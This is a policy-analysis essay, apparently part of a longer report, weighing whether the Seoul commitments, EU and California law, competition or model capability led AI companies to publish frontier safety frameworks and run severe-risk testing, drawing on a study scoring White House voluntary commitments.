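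A company's nationality predicts whether it has published a framework at least as well as signing does. None of the index's three Chinese companies has published one, although Z.ai signed in Seoul. Two other Chinese signatories, 01.AI and MiniMax, had not published one by December 2025. This fits the legal explanation, because Chinese rules require security assessments but not a public framework for catastrophic risk. It also shows that the promise alone was not enough to make these three signatories publish a framework.

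Mistral signed the Seoul commitments and the whole EU code but has published no framework, which counts against both the commitments and the law as causes. If it has given the AI Office a framework that outsiders can't see, then the law, not the Seoul commitments, got it to produce one.

Signing the code is weak evidence that a company tests its models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed in full, including many small ones. The experts who drafted the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have models advanced enough to fall under it. For any other company, signing that chapter adds no obligations. IBM signed the code without publishing a framework for severe risks. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which suggests that it wasn't trying to avoid safety rules in particular.

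Z.ai's case also fits poorly with the view that dangerous models lead to testing. Its GLM-5 model roughly matched Muse Spark on CyberGym, but Z.ai did not publish a comparable set of hacking tests. Dangerous abilities seem to lead to testing mainly when a company is already looking for them or when someone else can force it to.

### The earlier promises to the White House

Many of these companies had promised to test for severe risks before Seoul. In 2023, Amazon, Cohere, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to look for biological, chemical and cyber dangers.

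In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen signatories on each. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The evidence ran to 31 December 2024, six weeks before the Paris summit.

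The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six companies that were in the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, and the other ten averaged 40.7%. The scores measure disclosure as much as conduct, because a company that did the work without disclosing it would score badly.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher, averaging 69.0% compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. This is almost the same finding as the one about Forum members, because the July group was the six Forum members plus Inflection AI. Inflection scored 36.7%, below the September average, so signing early doesn't seem to have helped it much.

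Membership in the Frontier Model Forum could plausibly improve a company's behaviour. The Forum publishes technical reports partly meant to help companies keep voluntary commitments. It also tells developers in its guidance that outside assessments "do not replace" internal safety processes, which is an argument for having evaluators on staff. Membership also raised scores directly, because one indicator measured whether a company took part in a forum that shares information about risks. But that indicator was worth only 3.3 percentage points, and the gap in scores is almost 34.

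Most of the gap probably reflects the kind of company that joins the Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in the same month that they made their promises to the White House, so they were already interested in the subject. Wang and colleagues similarly suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better. Money matters too, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Apple and IBM had far more revenue than Anthropic and scored much lower. The six members were all building or selling some of the most advanced general-purpose models, so they had more to test and more people watching them.

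Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, the same month as the Seoul summit. Both scored 66.7% at the end of the year, the lowest of the six members but well above every non-member. With both events in the same month and no earlier scores, it is impossible to tell whether the Forum, Seoul or neither made a difference.

The individual indicators are more informative about Seoul than the averages. By the end of 2024, only Google and Inflection had earned the point for empowering trust and safety teams, which required a company to identify such a team and show that it had enough resources or authority. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming across all the dangers listed in the White House commitments. None of the seven late adopters in the study had done so, seven months after Seoul and more than a year after their promises to the White House. A general promise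 to test had produced little public evidence. Seoul added a specific document with a due date, and most of those documents appeared on time.

There is less evidence of influence from customers than from peer companies. Cohere's framework focuses on harms that matter to business customers, which is roughly what one would expect if customers were setting the priorities. A bank, for example, has good reason to worry about insecure code but little reason to worry about whether its chatbot knows virology. Customer pressure probably explains much of the ordinary product testing but little of the testing for catastrophic risks.

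### Weaker promises to pause

If companies had built their testing to honor the Seoul commitments, they should also have kept the most important promise in them, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they can't keep within their limits. But the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally as they approach a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The Institute's reviewers wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

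This finding counts against the Seoul explanation, though not decisively. Testing demands much less of a company than a pause does, so a promise may be enough to secure testing but not a pause. The finding also counts against the idea that companies simply became more careful as their models became more dangerous. The Institute published it in the same year that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers, when a more careful company would have had reason not to weaken a promise to stop.

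Competition explains it better, since a company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind expressed support for slowing or pausing development, but only if other leading companies stopped at the same time and under the same terms.

The laws may even have encouraged the retreat. Once California could hold a company to its own framework under SB 53, an unconditional promise to pause became a legal risk, which lawyers tend to remove. Anthropic's third version appeared in February 2026 and Meta's replacement in April, both after SB 53 took effect. But OpenAI's second version dates from April 2025, months before California passed the law, so the law is at most part of the reason.

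### Which explanation fits best

There is fairly strong evidence that the Seoul commitments led most of the late adopters to publish their first frameworks, or at least to publish them when they did. The timing is hard to explain otherwise, especially for G42, Naver and Cohere. Without the commitments, some of these companies might have published nothing.

Moderate evidence suggests that more capable models and the law did more than the Seoul commitments to cause the testing itself. The models Meta was building and the rivals it wanted to catch seem to be the main reasons for its testing, and it would probably have a similar team today without the Seoul summit. At xAI, the law shaped the frameworks and may have pushed the company to test more in 2026, although Grok's growing skill at hacking would also have been a good reason. Amazon's early tests are the main evidence that the commitments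 led to testing. Microsoft has published a framework but no test results, so there is very little to explain in its case.

The Seoul commitments may also have contributed indirectly to the laws. In its findings for the RAISE Act, New York's legislature noted that major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice". Lawmakers could more easily require a document that a dozen companies had already written. But Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks before the summit, and lawmakers might have copied those.

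Internal records would answer the question much better than publication dates. The most useful would be a list of everyone who tested for severe risks at each company on 20 May 2024, the day before the announcement, along with the hiring plans at the time. If Meta had already approved most of its evaluation posts by then, the commitments can't have caused those posts. Later requests for staff would also help, because managers usually have to justify them. A request that cites the Paris deadline would suggest that the commitments prompted it, one from the legal department would suggest SB 53 or EU rules, and one made after an alarming test result would suggest concern about the model. The start dates of contracts with firms such as Faculty and Nemesys would show whether outside testing began before the commitments.

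The AI Office may already have some of this information, because it has been discussing risk assessment with developers since 2025. Companies could also publish it themselves. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making a promise, signatories report what they did to keep it and whether they would have done it anyway. The original Seoul signatories' reports would have been due in November 2024, before the EU duties and California's law made the causes so hard to separate.
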